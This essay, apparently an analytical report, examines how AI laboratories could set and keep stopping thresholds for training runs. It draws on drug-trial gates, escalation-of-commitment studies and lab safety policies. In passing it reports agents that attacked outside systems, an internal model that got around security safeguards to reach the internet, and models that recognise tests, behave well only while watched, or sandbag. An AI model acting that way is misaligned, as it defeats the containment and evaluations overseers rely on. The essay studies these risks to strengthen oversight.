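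Harm from a drug trial also falls mostly on the people taking the drug, who have agreed to take part, so researchers can limit the harm by treating one person first. Starting with one AI agent offers less protection. An agent with internet access may be able to copy itself, and it can attack systems whose owners never agreed to take part, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. An AI laboratory therefore has to test its containment before it can rely on starting with one agent.

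Most phase III trials have a control group. The heart trial's monitors could tell that the drugs were killing people because similar patients on placebo were dying less often. A laboratory can compare a model with an earlier checkpoint, or run the same tasks with and without a safeguard, but it can't compare a world that has the model with one that doesn't. If cyberattacks rose after a release, it would be hard to tell how many the model had caused.

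Unlike a drug, a model might also detect a test and behave well until it ends. Repeating the test would then add little, because the same bad models would pass each time. Suppose the 20% of bad models that pass one test do so because they detect it, and that they detect the other four as well. Requiring two alarms out of five would then be worth only about 4 to the pessimist instead of 62.

No regulator has to approve each stage of AI training. A drug company that wants to ignore a bad phase I result still has to get its next trial past the FDA and an ethics board, while an AI laboratory's leaders can waive their own gate. AI laboratories also have much less experience to learn from. Norstella can calculate a 28% pass rate for phase II because companies have tested so many drugs. A laboratory that finishes only a few large training runs a year may need many years to learn how often dangerous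 models pass its gates.

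## Setting the thresholds at which training must stop

No regulator will stop an AI laboratory's training run, so the laboratory's leaders have to decide which results would make them stop. A stopping threshold is a measured value, fixed in advance, at which training must halt or new safeguards must be in place. If the leaders write one down before a run starts, they will find it harder to argue later that an alarming result doesn't count.

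### From a forecast to a rule

To set a threshold, a laboratory picks something it can measure and estimates the level at which its safeguards would no longer be adequate. It sets the threshold below that level to allow for forecast error and growth between tests. It also states what will happen when a model reaches the threshold.

Suppose a laboratory is worried about cyberattacks. It measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, at 50% success. Its security staff estimate that the safeguards would fail against a model with a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Because horizons grow by doubling, the laboratory divides by its margins instead of subtracting them:

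$$T = \frac{D}{f \times 2^{\,i/d}}$$

Here T is the threshold, D is the estimate of 160 hours, i is the number of months between tests, and d is the doubling time in months. The factor f allows for the safeguards failing earlier than the staff expect.

The laboratory can derive f from the stakes. In the running example, it should stop once the chance that the model is too capable for its safeguards exceeds 9.1%. Suppose the staff's uncertainty about the true level, measured in doublings, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75. There is then a 9.1% chance that the true level is at least one doubling below the estimate, so f is 2. If the standard deviation is 1.5 doublings, f is 4. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the thresholds are:

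| Months between tests | Threshold with the narrower forecast range (f = 2) | Threshold with the wider forecast range (f = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 hours | 33 hours |
| 3 | 45 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 | 25 hours | 13 hours |

Doubling the uncertainty halves the threshold in this example, and testing every six months instead of every three lowers it almost as much. If the current model has a horizon of 27 hours, the laboratory can keep training under either range if it tests monthly, but only under the narrower range if it tests quarterly. If it tests every six months, it must stop now. Executives who want to keep training therefore have a reason to pay for more frequent tests, or for attacks on their own safeguards that would narrow the range.

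A larger loss also requires a lower threshold. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 1% and f rises from 2 to about 3.4. With quarterly tests, the threshold then falls from 45 hours to about 27, which the current model has already reached.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to calculate such margins. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer, with tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests can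 justify a longer interval, but at the current pace they would have to be much better.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a date

Suppose one of the laboratory's leaders expects horizons to double every 3.6 months and another expects them to double every seven months. They adopt the 45-hour threshold, test quarterly, and start building stronger safeguards that will take six months to finish.

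If the first leader is right, the horizon will reach about 48 hours by the first test, and the laboratory will pause for three months until the safeguards are ready. If the second leader is right, the horizon will be about 36 hours at the first test, and training will continue. The horizon will reach about 49 hours by the second test, but the safeguards will be ready by then, so the laboratory won't need to pause. The leaders can adopt the rule without agreeing on whose forecast is better, because it depends on test results rather than forecasts.

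Their disagreement about speed still affects the margin for growth between tests. The second leader would set the threshold at 59 hours and would expect the stricter threshold of 45 hours to stop training almost three months too early. Agreement about the pace of progress matters less when a laboratory tests more often. With monthly tests, the two leaders would choose 66 and 72 hours, and by the second leader's forecast the lower threshold would stop training less than a month too early.

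A threshold does much less to settle other disputes. If one leader thinks the safeguards would fail at 40 hours and another thinks they would hold at 1,000, they disagree about D, and they can't resolve that by testing the model's horizon. They may also disagree about whether the test measures the dangerous ability, or about which safeguards would be adequate. A leader who believes that stopping would let a worse company shape the future may reject any threshold that applies to only one laboratory.

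The formula also assumes steady growth. Someone who expects abilities to appear suddenly, perhaps within a few days of reinforcement learning, won't trust a margin based on a doubling time. Testing after a fixed amount of training, as well as after a fixed number of months, would partly address this objection.

A sceptic may agree to a threshold only because they don't expect a model to reach it. Their agreement does little good if they plan to dispute the rule when it applies. The leaders could ask each other, before adopting the rule, whether they would stop training if tomorrow's test showed 45 hours. Anyone who says no disagrees about the danger or the safeguards, and it is better to discover that before the run starts.

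### What company policies require during training

Most safeguards in laboratories' policies apply at release, when customers could misuse a model. A model can also escape or be stolen during training, so a policy needs separate rules for that period.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. It reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

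Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the calculation above. DeepMind defines critical capability levels and runs "early warning" tests, each with an alert threshold low enough to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Under the February 2025 version, DeepMind may respond to an alert by putting further development on hold, but a hold isn't automatic. In September 2025, DeepMind extended its safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research. Either company may have changed its rules since these versions.

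Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the policy, if Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would compare any model in pretraining with that one and pause training if the new model was equally capable.

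Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, for competitive reasons. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish reports on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. So, apart from the clauses that depend on competitors, Anthropic's leaders now decide whether a dangerous result stops training.

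The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and accepts that the company had given the impression that it was binding itself to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. A threshold can't reassure rivals or the public if they expect the company to rewrite it before it applies.

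The new policy's threshold for automated AI research also shows how hard it can be to choose something measurable. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress, probably because of automation, reaches twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

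In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and tentatively attributed this mostly to AI. That estimate puts the company very close to meeting this second test. If the speedup was instead a one-time gain from large-scale RL, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. The decision therefore depends on the disputed cause of the speedup as well as its measured size, and Anthropic makes that decision itself. In February, the company already found it hard to rule out having reached its previous threshold for AI research, saying that this required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

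Several of the pauses in 2026, including Anthropic's halt to some reinforcement learning, followed incidents rather than test scores. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Laboratories could decide in advance that such incidents will stop training. An escape from a test environment is easier to recognize than a doubling in the rate of progress, but a rule based on escapes takes effect only after the safeguards have failed once.

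### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures in November 2026, he also proposed a threshold for the whole industry. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The industry would then set further limits in the same way.

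Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behavior in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve. Reaching the milestone would therefore require a research breakthrough, which nobody can schedule, so a limit meant to last months could last years. Developers would also have to agree on how often a new monitor must catch a misbehaving model, and which models to test it on, before they could tell whether they had reached the milestone.

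Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not set the first limit at a particular value. A laboratory that has just finished a model at 0.76 will reach 0.70 in under five months at the pace since February 2026, in about 13 months at the average pace since 2022, or in almost three years at the pace before February. Its leaders could accept the limit whichever pace they expect.

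A limit meant to take effect before those capabilities appear should be higher than 0.70, such as 0.72, because log-perplexity falls as models improve. It needs little margin for improvement between tests, because engineers can measure log-perplexity throughout pretraining and forecast the final value before they start. It needs a much larger margin for uncertainty about which abilities will appear at which level, but nobody knows how large that margin should be.

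Log-perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. A laboratory with better algorithms can train a stronger model without using more computing power, so a limit on computing power would not prevent the improvement. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers log-perplexity for this reason, and Cotra calls it "a natural metric to track" and to base limits on.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Pre-training perplexity is difficult to compare across laboratories, is not tied to tests that people can act on, and misses advances outside pretraining. Its lowest possible value is also unknown.

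Scores are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage. If one company divides it into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.70, a company that divides it into 1,250 will score only 0.56, because it spreads the same total error over more tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first.

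OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since evaluators can divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set. Davidmanheim still objects on grounds of trust, arguing that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

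The second weakness, that the score is detached from useful tests, is harder to fix, because a laboratory can't tell from a score of 0.70 which safeguards it needs. The unknown floor raises a similar problem. Log-perplexity can't fall to zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows how low it can go, so a drop of 0.02 might be a small or large part of the progress still possible. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about either weakness, because they think both mainly affect when to apply a limit, and they want to slow down now. That won't persuade a leader who wants to know why training should stop at 0.70 and not 0.60.

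Progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem. Ivanov estimates that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open-weight models carry over to the leading laboratories. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter AI despite the cap.

Another problem is that a cap based on log-perplexity would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable reasoning model, o3. GPT-4.5 has the lower log-perplexity but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

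Kaplan also worries that laboratories facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In reply to complaints about progress outside pretraining, Larsen and colleagues say that an incomplete limit is still better than none and could lead to limits on other kinds of training. But such a limit could increase the risk if it moves effort toward a more dangerous kind of training, as Kaplan fears. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

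### Gaming the limit and storing up progress

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could make its log-perplexity look worse without making its model much weaker. In their example, a model never outputs the letter Z because it gives zero probability to every token containing it. Since the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, the model's average error is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler change may be enough. Suppose a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 becomes about seven times less confident about the right answer on one token in every hundred. Its log-perplexity rises to 0.71, back on the permitted side of a 0.70 limit.

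Auditors could read the training code and data, and could give the model extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. But gaming can be hard to define, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the score. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues think it is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, and they expect auditors to catch the worst cases and improve the standard over time.

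Their other main criticism is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms but could not use them in larger runs. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, this unused progress could allow a sudden jump in capability. Someone could also steal the algorithms and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang and note that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. They think the delay is still worthwhile unless faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

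Larsen and colleagues support the proposal overall, though they prefer other ways to slow AI. They want a third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki doesn't say who would do so. Without a third party, each company would decide for itself whether its new tokenizer was an improvement or a way to evade the threshold.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research on more capable successors, so that staff have time to study the model first. Unlike a gate, the wait ends on a fixed date, whatever the test results are.

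Two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor. In a 14-day wait, they would do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so the company would lose a little over two days. It would lose more if the new model were a bigger improvement, but the wait also matters most in that case.

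Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). On the same assumptions, that wait would lose 10 to 15 days. It would give evaluators time to run more than a first round of tests. Larsen and colleagues point out that waits create an overhang too, because the company has a stronger model ready to use as soon as the wait ends.

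A fixed wait is easy to agree on because nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous, though executives will still argue about which models advance the frontier. The wait also doesn't prevent a model from causing harm during training or while staff are testing it. It would be more useful with a stopping threshold, so that a bad result during the wait would automatically extend it.

### When tests miss the danger

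A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check whether a model has reached it, and tests can make a model look weaker than it is. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

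The laboratory can add a margin for this kind of error. If better techniques could double the horizon in the hacking example, the threshold with quarterly tests should fall from 45 hours to about 22. The current model, at 27 hours, would already be over it. Retesting an older model with newer techniques would help the laboratory estimate the size of this margin.

A model that recognizes a test is a more difficult problem, because no fixed margin can correct for it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behavior in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks its actions have real consequences. The suspicion doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything, since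 a well-behaved model could be just as suspicious.

A model that recognizes when it is being tested can distort tests of behavior more easily than tests of ability. A badly aligned model can pass a behavior test just by acting well for a while, but to hide a skill it has to fail deliberately and convincingly, which researchers call sandbagging. A threshold based on hacking ability is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than one based on a model's apparent honesty. Log-perplexity is probably even less vulnerable, because engineers calculate it from the model's predictions rather than its choices. But Pachocki's limit would still rely on behavioral evidence, because developers would need that evidence to show that a new monitor works.

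Even moderate test recognition can make a gate useless. Suppose the test in the running example would catch 80% of bad models, but half of those recognize it and behave well, so it catches only 40%. After a clear result, the pessimist's estimate of the risk falls from 30% to only about 22%, so the pessimist still wants to stop. After an alarm, the optimist's estimate rises from 2% to only about 7.5%, so the optimist still wants to continue.

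## Why organizations continue projects they should stop

A stopping threshold protects people only if the laboratory's leaders obey it when a model crosses it. By then they will have spent months and a lot of money on the training run, and some will have assured colleagues that the safeguards would hold. In other fields, people in that position often carry on. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.

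Researchers have proposed several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. People may be overconfident, or hate to waste money they have already spent. They may update too slowly when new evidence contradicts an early belief, or want to defend a decision they made themselves. Continuing may also benefit them personally, even though it harms the organization. These causes all produce the same visible behavior, so much of the research tries to distinguish between them.

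### Drug companies with only one drug

Cancer drugs are a useful comparison because some of the companies testing them have dozens of drugs to choose from and others have one. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies entered into phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, which had drugs on the market or nearly there, tested 139 of them. Early-stage companies, which had no product yet and usually only one or two drugs in development, tested the other 96.

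Suppose a manager is deciding whether to pay for phase II. If p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now, the company should go ahead when

$$pX - I \ge A$$

But a manager whose job or expertise depends on the drug has a private reason to continue. If that reason is worth b, the manager will go ahead when

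$$pX - I + b \ge A$$

and will therefore accept drugs with a lower chance of success. An executive who chooses among many drugs has less reason to favor any particular one. The results fit this account, especially when we divide the early-stage companies by how much cash they held.

| | Mature | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
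| Entered phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Share of those that entered phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Share of all phase I drugs that got that far | 16% | 13% | 2% |

Early-stage companies with plenty of money were the most willing to continue, and only one of the 31 drugs they took into phase II reached phase III. Tumors shrank in about 4% of their phase II patients, compared with 12% for mature companies. Small companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the seven that reached the market had average first-year sales of $12.7 million, compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs. Small companies therefore don't appear to have been accepting lower odds of success in pursuit of larger rewards, which could have been reasonable.

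The last row of the table suggests that bad stopping decisions explain only part of the difference. If the cash-rich companies had merely applied a lower standard, they would have advanced the good drugs as well as some bad ones, and about as many of their original drugs should have reached phase III, but far fewer did. Probably either their drugs were weaker from the start or the companies were worse at running or funding trials. Guedj and Scharfstein also note that b could represent a manager's excessive optimism, so their data can't show whether managers knew they were making bad bets.

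Having an outside partner didn't seem to help. Of the early-stage companies' drugs, 62.5% were developed in an alliance, typically with a large company that helped pay for the trials, and these drugs advanced about as often as the rest. Large companies have incentive problems too. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026) reports that drug companies reward project leaders for how quickly a compound advances, which gives the leaders a reason to skip studies that might stop it.

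### Inventors who ignore advice to stop

Independent inventors mostly spend their own time and money, so conflicts between managers and shareholders can't explain why they persist. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed inventors who had asked experts to evaluate their ideas. Of those the experts advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their ideas and 51% kept spending time on them.

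The advice was good. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the Canadian evaluation program gave 411 inventions its lowest grade. Only five of them reached the market, and none succeeded.

The survey measured optimism separately from overconfidence in one's own judgment, though people often call both overconfidence. Optimists, who generally expect things to turn out well, spent 166% more than pessimists after hearing that they should quit. Inventors were more overconfident in their judgment than the general population, meaning they were more often sure of answers that turned out to be wrong, but this had no effect on whether they persisted. In a thesis on inventors who sought similar advice, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza found that an illusion of control also influenced whether they continued, and that inventors who had put in more time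 gave the advice less weight.

Inventors who had spent more before the evaluation also spent more after it. This may reflect a reluctance to waste past spending, but a better idea, or more faith in it, could also lead an inventor to spend more both before and after.

### Whether past spending matters by itself

To isolate the effect of sunk costs, which are costs nobody can recover, a researcher needs people to pay different amounts for reasons unrelated to how much they value the project. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) uses company mergers in which the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises before the deal closes, the buyer pays more than it expected for the same business.

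Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these market-driven changes in cost made companies 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later. For example, a 20% chance of selling would fall to a little over 18%. The effect was stronger in companies with ample funds, as in the cancer trials. Guenzel found no effect in mergers that fixed the price in dollars, where market movements could not change the cost.

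These are real decisions about large sums (the median acquisition cost $99 million), so they deserve more weight than answers to hypothetical scenarios. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), participants with money at stake were less likely to continue a project if they had invested more in its first stage. The usual sunk cost bias appeared only when the researchers used hypothetical scenarios.

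*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples of the sunk cost fallacy come from organizations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. Guenzel's evidence partly contradicts this. The sunk cost effect shrank by 30% to 50% once the chief executive who had made the acquisition left, and it was no stronger among younger chief executives, even though they have longer careers to protect. So psychology probably plays a part, but the measured effect is much too small to explain why managers persist against overwhelming evidence.

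Being close to completion may matter more. Keil et al. (2000) compared software projects that had escalated with projects that had not, and tested four explanations: self-justification, attitudes to loss, conflicting incentives, and the pull of nearing completion. All four helped distinguish the two groups, but the last did so best, correctly classifying more than 70% of the projects in each. Krieger's drug data fit this too, since companies reacted less to a competitor's failure when their own project was in its final stage.

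### Personal responsibility and slow updating

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started this line of research. Staw asked 240 business students to divide research money between two divisions of an invented company. Some students chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how that division had performed and gave them another $20 million to allocate. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. Students in the other groups gave the division that got the first $10 million roughly $8 million to $9 million.

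Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their own earlier decisions. Researchers have not always been able to reproduce this result. Singer and Singer repeated part of the experiment in the 1980s, and 96 people who had chosen a failing project gave it an average of only 46% of the money.

Later experiments had managers review a project several times. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, found that managers reviewing an innovative product were more committed to it than managers reviewing an incremental one. Their 2002 article, *Escalation of Commitment During New Product Development*, reported that managers who had started a project were less likely than those who took it over to see that it was failing, and more likely to keep funding it. A frontier model is a highly innovative product, and the executives who review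 a training run are often the ones who approved it.

But managers who start a project usually also believe in it, so the effects of responsibility and belief are hard to separate. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes an experiment designed to separate them. The 142 participants, MBA students and midlevel managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved truck valve. One group decided whether to launch, knowing that success would put them on a fast track to senior management. The other group only gave an anonymous opinion of the valve's prospects, and a boss made the decision.

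Everyone then learned that after two years the valve had a disappointing market share because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The company would do better to sell the equipment than to continue. The researchers excluded 12 people who had not wanted to launch the valve, or presumably would not have wanted to. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

Participants who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue. But when the researchers accounted for each person's current beliefs about the valve's prospects, responsibility no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.12). Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that people who began with a high opinion of the valve didn't lower it enough, whether or not they had made the decision. With only 130 participants, the study doesn't rule out some direct effect of responsibility,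 but it does suggest that people can escalate a commitment somebody else made.

In the running example, updating a little too slowly is enough to keep the project going. An alarm from the laboratory's test is eight times as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will hold, so an optimist who gives it full weight stops. An optimist who treats the alarm as only four times as likely raises the estimated probability of failure from 2% to about 7.5%, which is still below the break-even probability of 9.1%, and continues. Slow updating has the same effect here as using a test that catches half as many bad models.

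*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research, found that sunk costs and personal responsibility were both associated with greater escalation. Neither result is therefore likely to be an accident of one experiment. But Chip Heath had argued in 1995 that most such studies did not control for what people believed at the start. Pooling studies with this gap cannot show how much of the apparent effect of responsibility is due to those beliefs.

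### When continuing is rational for the person deciding

No correction of anyone's beliefs will help if the person deciding is better off continuing. In the running example, the loss of 1,000 includes harm to outsiders. Suppose the laboratory would keep the whole gain of 100 but bear only 200 of the loss. Its own break-even probability is then

$$\frac{100}{100 + 200} \approx 33\%$$

Even the pessimist, at 30%, would expect a small profit of 10 from continuing. Perfectly calibrated leaders who ignored sunk costs could therefore still run a risk more than three times as high as the example justifies. The managers in Guedj and Scharfstein's model take risks at their shareholders' expense, but here the shareholders might be content while the public would bear the harm.

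The same reasoning applies within a company. A research director whose reputation depends on the next model benefits personally from finishing it. If we add a benefit of 50 to the value of continuing, the director's break-even probability rises from 9.1% to 13.6%, and a director who sincerely estimates the risk at 11% will vote to continue. Colleagues who treat this vote as a forecasting mistake will waste time arguing about forecasts, when the cause is the director's personal benefit.

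### The remedies researchers have tested

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives, using a product launch much like the valve case. All twenty academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. Between 45% and 100% of the executives chose to continue, depending on the condition. Even in the control condition, 14 of 41 did.

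The two remedies that worked best were having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule already set for them and giving the later decision to someone new. Giving the decision to someone new worked slightly better, but neither remedy reduced commitment to the level of the control condition. Better information made little difference, and neither did having executives set their own stopping rule at launch.

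The failure of self-set rules should worry AI laboratories, because they write their own thresholds. An executive who expects a project to succeed may set a lenient rule, or feel free to reinterpret it later because they wrote it. The result suggests that the leaders of a training run should not choose its threshold. It doesn't show that every internal rule is useless, since a company's security staff or board could write one from outside the project team.

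In the valve experiment, participants who had only given an opinion before the launch still clung to it, so the other remedy may not help much if the newcomer has absorbed the original team's forecasts. A laboratory would do better to choose someone who has not yet formed a view of the model, and to show that person the test results before the team's interpretation of them. Lilly's Chorus unit similarly kept its staff from becoming attached to any one drug.

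Field evidence also supports changing the decision-maker. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for bad loans and more write-offs. Some of those write-offs may have been excessive, because new managers can make themselves look good by blaming losses on their predecessors. Guenzel's result is less open to this problem because it concerns only the response to a chance change in cost. On that evidence, a new chief executive removes between a third and a half of the sunk-cost effect, leaving at least half of it in place.

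A remedy can also encourage people to hide the problem. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied a large bank that monitored risky borrowers more closely and sometimes moved their loans to different staff. It found that these measures could reduce escalation, but that loan officers avoided classifying borrowers as risky. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous. If a rule takes a training run away from its leaders after a bad result, they have a reason to keep bad results off the record.

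### The case for persistence

Optimistic leaders also achieve things that cautious ones don't attempt. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), Galasso and Simcoe classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options that most people would have cashed in, since keeping them is a bet on their own company. Among large public companies between 1980 and 1994, the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a roughly 25% to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The association was stronger in more competitive industries.

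Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh studied a later period, 1993 to 2003, in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012). Companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations for the same spending, though only in innovative industries. Their share prices were also more volatile. Companies with good prospects may choose bold leaders, which would explain part of the association, but Galasso and Simcoe also found the association within the same company over time.

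Optimism has drawbacks that patent counts don't measure. *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* links overconfidence to sales forecasts that are too high. A shareholder might accept such errors in exchange for more inventions, because the company can lose at most what it put into a failed product. The tradeoff is worse when the loss from one failure can be ten times the gain from a success, as in the running example, and when people outside the company bear much of that loss.

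Companies can also stop too soon. Tobert recounts in *Lovastatin and beyond* (2003) how Merck suspended trials of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, in 1980 after hearing that a similar drug from the Japanese company Sankyo might have caused tumors in dogs. Sankyo gave up on its drug, but Merck ran more animal studies, found no such problem and eventually resumed trials. American regulators approved lovastatin in 1987, and it became the first statin on the market. The false alarm delayed the drug by several years, during which people died of heart attacks it might have prevented. But Merck could recover from its mistake because it had paused development rather than abandoned it.

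Most experiments on escalation can't detect mistakes like Sankyo's, because the researchers write a case in which stopping is right and count everyone who continues as biased. To detect people who quit too early, they would need a case in which continuing is right. Heath looked for such errors in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) and found that people often set a mental budget for a project and quit once they had spent it, even when finishing would have been worthwhile. The finding that 52% of people continued a doomed valve project therefore doesn't mean that organizations generally stop too rarely.

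### What carries over to AI training

All of these studies concern projects that disappoint, such as a valve that loses market share or a drug that doesn't shrink tumors. An AI laboratory may instead need to stop training because its model works better than anyone expected and its safeguards can't keep up. Most of the company would see that as success. Customers are eager for the model and benchmark scores are rising, so the usual signs that a project should end are missing.

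The research is easier to apply if we treat the safeguards as the project. The early positive belief is then that containment will hold, and the disappointing news is that an agent has escaped its test environment. An executive who clings to that belief can explain each escape as a configuration error and never lower their confidence in containment as a whole. Lilly's team did much the same with its psychosis drug, X32, when it explained away the brain scans.

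Overconfidence about the technology has a different effect. The optimist saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail, while the pessimist put these chances at 60% and 50%. Swapping their estimates of the model's danger gives two other kinds of executive: one who sees a 60% chance of danger but only a 10% chance that the safeguards will fail, and one who sees a 20% chance of danger but a 50% chance that they will fail.

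| | Chance the model becomes dangerous | Chance safeguards then fail | Risk | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the model and the safeguards | 60% | 10% | 6% | +34 |
| Doubtful about both | 20% | 50% | 10% | −10 |

The enthusiast continues training and the doubter stops, even though the enthusiast expects a much more powerful model. Someone who overestimates progress but judges the safeguards correctly will err toward pausing. To correct for overconfidence, a laboratory therefore needs to identify what its leaders are overconfident about. A general warning that they are too optimistic could lead them to lower their capability forecasts, which would weaken the case for a pause.

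Attachment to sunk costs probably affects AI training decisions too, but it discourages pausing less than canceling because a checkpoint preserves the work. The pressure to continue is likely to be greatest late in a run, when the laboratory has spent most of the budget and is close to finishing. Executives may have a good reason to favor finishing at that point, since the remaining cost is small compared with the value of a finished model. They would make the sunk-cost error only if they also counted the money already spent. They can check by asking whether they would finish the run if another company had given them the checkpoint for free.

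The comparison between drug companies suggests that pressure to continue also depends on whether a company has other sources of income. A laboratory with a single line of models resembles the early-stage drug companies more than a conglomerate does. If the laboratory has also just raised a lot of money, it can start the next stage without persuading anyone to fund it. This is only an analogy, because Guedj and Scharfstein studied drugs with poor prospects, and no comparable study of AI laboratories exists.

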